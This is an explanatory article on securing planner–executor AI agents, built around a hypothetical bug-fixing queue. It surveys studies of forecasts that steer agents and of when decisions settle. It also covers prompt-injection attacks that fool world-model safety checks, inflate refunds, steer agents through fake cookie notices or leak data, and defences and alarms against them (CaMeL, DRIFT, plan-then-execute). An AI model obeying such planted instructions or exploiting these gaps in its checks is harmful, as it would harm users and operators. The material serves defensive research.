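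The executor's prompt also made a difference. One version of Qwen3-4B had the 12% figure when its prompt asked it to answer as a member of the public in a survey, but 81% when the prompt made it a helpful assistant. Forecasts that are self-fulfilling with one executor prompt may stop being so, or even become self-defeating, after a team rewrites the prompt.

Armstrong also located the effect inside the models. Their internal state at the inserted answer depends on whether that answer is yes or no, and much of the difference lies along a single direction shared across topics. Removing this direction from a band of the model's layers left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the 19 models trained to follow instructions. The removal isn't a ready-made fix, because in one small Qwen3 model its gentlest form also reversed 40% of the answers to questions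 asked on their own.

For the bug queue, the harness could start a third of the runs with "I'll run the whole test suite before I finish" in the executor's own words, a third with "I won't need the whole test suite", and a third with a neutral sentence. Comparing the first two groups with the neutral group would show which sentence has an effect. This would measure commitment, used here to mean how much an earlier statement changes later behaviour from what the executor would have done anyway. An inserted sentence may still affect the executor differently from one it writes itself, a limit Armstrong points out in his own experiment.

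### When a decision settles

A forecast can only cause a decision that the executor hasn't yet made, so the test depends on when the executor's preference settles. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for that moment in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model moved through a small grid, picking up a key to open a door, and reasoned in text before each step. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. They counted the decision as settled at the first point after which its preferred move never changed.

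Over 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move settled a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. Where the model also announced its choice in words, the preference had usually settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter, and the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

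They then gave the model one situation together with the beginning of its reasoning about a different one. Across 396 of these mismatched pairs, the model gave 60% to 67% of the probability to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the situation it was given. This held even when the borrowed text was just the first tenth of the reasoning. At that stage the model is often still describing the board, so it may have been following wrong facts about its position rather than a borrowed decision. The facts-only group in the bug-queue trial controls for the same problem.

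In a cleaner test, Okcu and colleagues added a single sentence claiming that the model's second-ranked move was correct, and again forced an immediate choice.

| Probability of the eventual move beforehand | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Suggestions have a strong effect, but a weaker one once the model strongly prefers a move. The figures may overstate the effect in a real run, because the model could not continue reasoning and reject the suggestion. Direct edits to the model's internal state had much less effect. Pushing that state in a direction associated with a particular move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction.

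Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same thing on simpler tasks in May. Qwen3-4B had to decide, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and to write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated how much more likely the model was to conclude yes than no:

$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

The model counted as committed from the first point where the eventual answer had at least 88% of the probability ($|\delta|\ge2$) and stayed ahead until the answer became readable. On average, this point came 17 to 31 tokens before the answer, which began roughly 37 to 53 tokens into the response. Only the length of this gap is informative, because a commitment comes before the answer by definition.

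The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. On a harder task, comparing two sums, the model was right 84% of the time, and it committed to its wrong answers in advance too. The measure can only be applied in hindsight, since nobody can know at the time that a preference won't change again. The measurements alone also don't show that $\delta$ controls the answer. When Zhang and colleagues edited the model's internal state to shift $\delta$, the shifts were small and the written answers didn't reliably change.

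If the executor writes "I'll edit the script" near the end of its reasoning, it had probably already settled on the edit, so the team shouldn't conclude that the sentence caused it. The sentence may still affect what the executor does twenty steps later, when it decides what to do about the test suite. A planner's forecast in the opening prompt comes before all of this reasoning, so it has the best chance of changing the executor's decision.

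### Asking afterwards

The executor's own account, given after it has finished, is poor evidence of whether it had always meant to skip the test suite, although asking for it would be much easier. Shkolnikov (2026) shows why in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof that the model had already made it.

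An experimenter showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text. A model's state depends only on its text so far, so no run could hold a choice that another run didn't. When the experimenter later asked what the model had chosen, it readily named an option, but the answers across runs were spread over all ten, so the model made the choice only when it answered.

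When the text did contain a choice, the models kept to it. When told that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the harness put a sampled option in the conversation, the models followed it in about 99% of later branches. They also gave reasons for choices that sampling had made, so a convincing explanation is no better evidence than the report itself.

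This doesn't conflict with the evidence that preferences settle before a model writes them down. Okcu and Zhang and their colleagues measured the model's probabilities at the time, in conversations that already contained the information needed for a decision, while Shkolnikov's warning is about later reports. An executor could also make a real secret choice in its private reasoning, but the choice lasts only if the harness keeps that reasoning in the context.

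To check for an early decision, the team can have the harness save the executor's full context and repository just after the first edit to the date parser, then start 20 separate continuations from that point at the usual temperature. If all 20 skip the suite, the decision was probably already implicit in the context. If 12 run it and 8 don't, the decision was still open at that point, with about a 60% chance of running the suite, even if the executor's later output describes an earlier decision. The temperature has to be above zero because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that always picks its most likely token will repeat the same ending from any point on its path. Agreement between the continuations would then not be evidence of an early decision.

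## Protecting forecasts and plans from manipulation

An attacker may want a forecast to be wrong, especially if the harness uses forecasts to approve actions. Suppose the harness uses a world model to predict what each script will do, and the executor runs any script whose predicted result looks harmless. To get a harmful script run, an attacker then only has to make its predicted result look harmless.

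A planner that compares many actions can run into a world model's mistakes by accident, and an attacker can deliberately search for them. If the model correctly predicts 99% of harmful scripts and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 300 variants on a private copy has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it gets wrong, and the team would see only that variant.

### Fooling a world model

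*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) studies an agent that checks terminal commands with a world model before running them. In its threat model, the attacker controls part of the agent's input, for example by planting text where the agent will read it (a prompt injection). A wrong prediction could lead the agent to run a malicious command or a program that ties up the machine for hours. The attacker could also run up costs with a script whose predicted output is enormous, since the agent's operator pays for the world model to write that output and for the agent to read it. The world model's predictions might also leak secrets, because its context holds the whole session, including any password that the executor created and later deleted.

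The researchers sorted prediction errors into seven classes and tested each with 100 short scripts written by a free language model. They ran every script in a sandbox for up to 30 seconds and compared the real output with the predictions of two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). The table shows how often the predicted output was exactly right.

| Class | Source of the error | Qwen | CWM |
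|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | No method can predict every program's running time | 48% | 31% |
| Randomness | The result depends on chance or on which process finishes first | 31% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | The machine's software differs from what the model learned | 41% | 9% |
| External environment | The result depends on a network, clock or device | 5% | 11% |
| Long output | The model loses count or never stops | 25% | 16% |
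| Misleading code | The code resembles a familiar routine but works differently | 91% | 31% |
| Injected instructions | Text in the script tells the model what to predict | 96% | 55% |

Imgrund and colleagues call the first four classes fundamental, because a better model would still lack the information it needs. They think better models could fix the other three. Qwen-AgentWorld already resisted nearly all the injected instructions, although these are a standard attack on language models.

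The paper's headline success rate of up to 95% corresponds to Qwen-AgentWorld's errors on the external environment. It measures how often predictions were wrong, with a wrong clock time counting as much as a hidden deletion. Imgrund and colleagues published no complete attack and knew of no public agent system that relies on a world model.

A harness might check only whether the world model expects a script to finish without an error. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, the number that signals success or failure, for 91% of scripts, and CWM did so for 77%. Always predicting success would have scored 87%, because 612 of the 700 scripts finished without an error. On the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld was right 49% of the time and CWM 1%. Both models lean towards predicting success, so a safety check that relied on them could approve scripts that fail.

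The researchers recommend giving the world model details of the real machine and limiting running time, memory and output. The harness can also itself look up values such as the date, as long as the real run uses the same values. Repeating a prediction may show that the result depends on chance. If the bug queue uses a disposable copy of the repository instead, the copy should have no network access. A script may still behave differently on the real machine. A predicted result alone shouldn't be enough to approve anything the team can't undo.

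### Attacking the planner or the executor

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whole planner–executor systems on 84 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack. It also included 120 attack tasks meant to cause harmful actions, leak private data or exhaust resources. Combining the user tasks with the harmful-action and data-leak attacks gave 1,680 test cases.

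Even without an attack, a weak planner reduced task success more than a weak executor did. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system completed only about 30% of tasks, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, it completed around 50%. Letting the planner remember earlier steps raised the success rate by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points in most pairings, while giving the executor memory helped little.

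Attacks on the planner were also more effective in most comparisons. The table shows how often an inserted attack caused the intended harmful action. The GPT system used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the Gemini system used Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles.

| Where the attacker's text went | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's input | 82% | 89% |
| The planner's message to the executor | 61% | 85% |
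| The executor's report to the planner | 76% | 78% |
| The planner's system prompt | 84% | 85% |
| The executor's system prompt | 71% | 85% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted planner passes its error on to every later step. With Gemini, though, it made no difference which system prompt the attacker changed. An attacker who can edit system prompts or internal messages has already broken into the harness. The first row is more worrying for the bug queue, because anyone who can file a bug report can write part of the planner's input.

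Dong and colleagues also report that systems better at their tasks were easier to attack. This is weak evidence, because they compared only three pairings in each model family and the differences were often small. Newer models can be both capable and resistant to attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of cases against an undefended GPT-4.1 system, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. They warn that attacks adapted to a model may succeed more often than the fixed attacks in their benchmark.

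### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

One defence is to make the planner finish its plan before the system reads anything an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. In its example, an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, and code enforces that list. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

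This property is called control-flow integrity. To see its limits, split each action $a_t$ into a tool $k_t$ and the arguments $x_t$ that the executor gives it:

$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=P(k_t\mid h_t)\;P(x_t\mid k_t,h_t)$$

A fixed list of calls sets the first factor to 1 for the planned tool, whatever the history $h_t$ contains. Any argument the plan doesn't specify still depends on that history, including any text the attacker wrote.

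CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea further. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, a privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan as a Python program. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. The program can contain branches, so a tool's output may affect which branch runs but can't add a new one. CaMeL also records where each value came from, which allows rules such as never emailing private data to an outsider.

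The bug queue doesn't meet the defence's main condition, because its planner reads reports from strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed plan gives no protection against instructions in the request itself. The team could have the planner work from a standard plan for each type of bug, or from a description written by staff, and let only the quarantined model read the original report.

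The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. An orchestrator retrieved information about job applicants from a database agent, then instructed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The orchestrator put the summary inside its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database therefore became part of the notification agent's plan, and the agent also emailed the data to the attacker.

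The proposed solution is to send instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner gets the instructions, while code passes the data directly to the tools. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with separate channels. The current software can still miss some indirect ways for untrusted data to influence a value, so its guarantee is weaker than the design's theoretical one. In the bug queue, the planner should likewise keep text from the bug report out of its instructions to the executor.

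### Harm inside a permitted step

Many attacks don't require the agent to take an extra step. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence claiming that policy requires $1,074.99. Issuing a refund is part of the task, so a check on the agent's choice of tool won't detect an overpayment.

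The researchers tested 90 cases like this with five models and varied how the attacker justified the same harmful result. One method was to plant a false forecast, such as a warning that a smaller refund would lead the buyer's bank to reverse the payment. Without a defence, false forecasts succeeded 13.7% of the time, direct instructions 15.0% and false rules 21.2%. A filter that removes suspicious text reduced the success rate of false forecasts to 2.7%. It worked less well against false statements about current facts, whose success rate fell from 18.6% to 12.1%, probably because they look like ordinary data.

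In tests with two models, two defences that check calls against a plan or policy blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls that the agents tried to make. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument in a call only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, that source would be the platform's record.

An attacker can also exploit a branch that is already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper's agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, and their plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped some versions of the attack but not all. A second model asked to check the notices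 had trouble blocking fake ones without also blocking real ones.

The bug queue has the same weakness if its plan has the executor install any library that the test suite reports as missing. A false error message could name the attacker's library. The harness can prevent this by installing only libraries from an approved list. But the most important argument in a bug fix is the text of the patch, which no list can specify in advance. Locking the order of steps therefore protects a coding executor less than it protects an assistant that books meetings, and someone still has to review the patch.

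### The cost in flexibility

A fixed plan works only if the planner can foresee the necessary steps. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark on which CaMeL had done well, required the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because a website asks for a login code partway through. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of these tasks with any of the four models they tested. Without a defence, the three commercial models among the four completed 52% to 60%.

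DRIFT, a less strict defence, did better. *ARGUS* (2026) describes DRIFT as drawing up an expected sequence of tools and a checklist of arguments, then checking departures from them during the run. With DRIFT, the same three models completed 30% to 37% of Li and colleagues' tasks, and attacks succeeded 1% to 3% of the time.

More elaborate plans can recover some flexibility. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches for whatever might appear on the screen, which took about 40 branches per plan, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance when the system gets five attempts at each task. On a single attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks.

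CaMeL may lower task success less when the models are stronger. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success by an average of 22 points across five models, and by only 13 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. But they ran it without any rules about arguments. When Zhang and colleagues used such rules, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.0% to 1.3%, but it also cut task completion from 95% to 13%. Some of the drop in attack success must come from the agents doing less, since an agent that rarely issues refunds can't issue many wrong ones. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. The models and tasks differ between these studies, but protecting the arguments seems to reduce task completion much more than fixing the order of steps does.

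### Treating a mismatch as an alarm

When a fixed plan isn't practical, the executor can choose its own actions while a detector flags any that don't match the forecast. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes such a detector, which flags runs whose steps break the expected order or don't make sense together.

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 1% of 1,000 runs, and the alarm catches 90% of attacks but also goes off in 5% of normal runs. It will then catch 9 attacks and raise about 50 false alarms.

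| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal runs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms are real, or about 15%. The same result follows from multiplying the odds of an attack before the alarm by how much more often the alarm goes off in attacked runs:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx 0.18$$

Odds of 0.18 to 1 equal a probability of 15%. Catching all ten attacks would raise this only to 17%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson, who applied it in 2000 to detecting computer break-ins.

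Prompt injection detectors have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one detector's alarms were real when a tenth of the inputs were attacks. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, 7% of its alarms would be real, even though the detector would be just as accurate.

Oota and colleagues found that normal runs often depart from the plan, which makes departures a particularly poor alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, fewer than 2% of the alarms in the example would be real. The bug queue needs forecasts that almost every normal run fulfils, such as "the executor will not open the file that holds the team's passwords, 99.9%". The team can check the 99.9% against past runs, though it needs thousands of them to measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

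A second alarm would help if its errors were independent of the first alarm's errors. If it were equally accurate, requiring both to go off would make 77% of alarms real and still catch 81% of attacks. In practice, their errors probably overlap, because an unusual but legitimate run can look suspicious in several ways. The false alarms in *DriftNet* (2026) included ordinary visits to unfamiliar websites and routine maintenance such as security updates. The detector gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability above 99%, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of them.

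Some attacks barely change the trajectory. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) found that a simple detector based on surface features caught 55% of attacks overall, but only 8% of those that took over part of a run. An inflated refund or a malicious line in a patch might not change the sequence of steps at all.

An attacker who can influence the forecast can prevent a mismatch between it and the executor's actions. If a bug report leads the planner to predict that the fix requires reading the password file, the forecast will include that step and will match what the executor does. The forecasts used to trigger alarms should therefore come from past runs or the team's own rules, and the harness should record them before any model reads the report.

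When an alarm goes off in the bug queue, the harness can hold the patch and cut off network access while someone reviews the trajectory. At the rates in the example, that means about six reviews per hundred runs. The harness can't recall anything the executor has already sent to an outside system, so it has to check such actions before the executor takes them.
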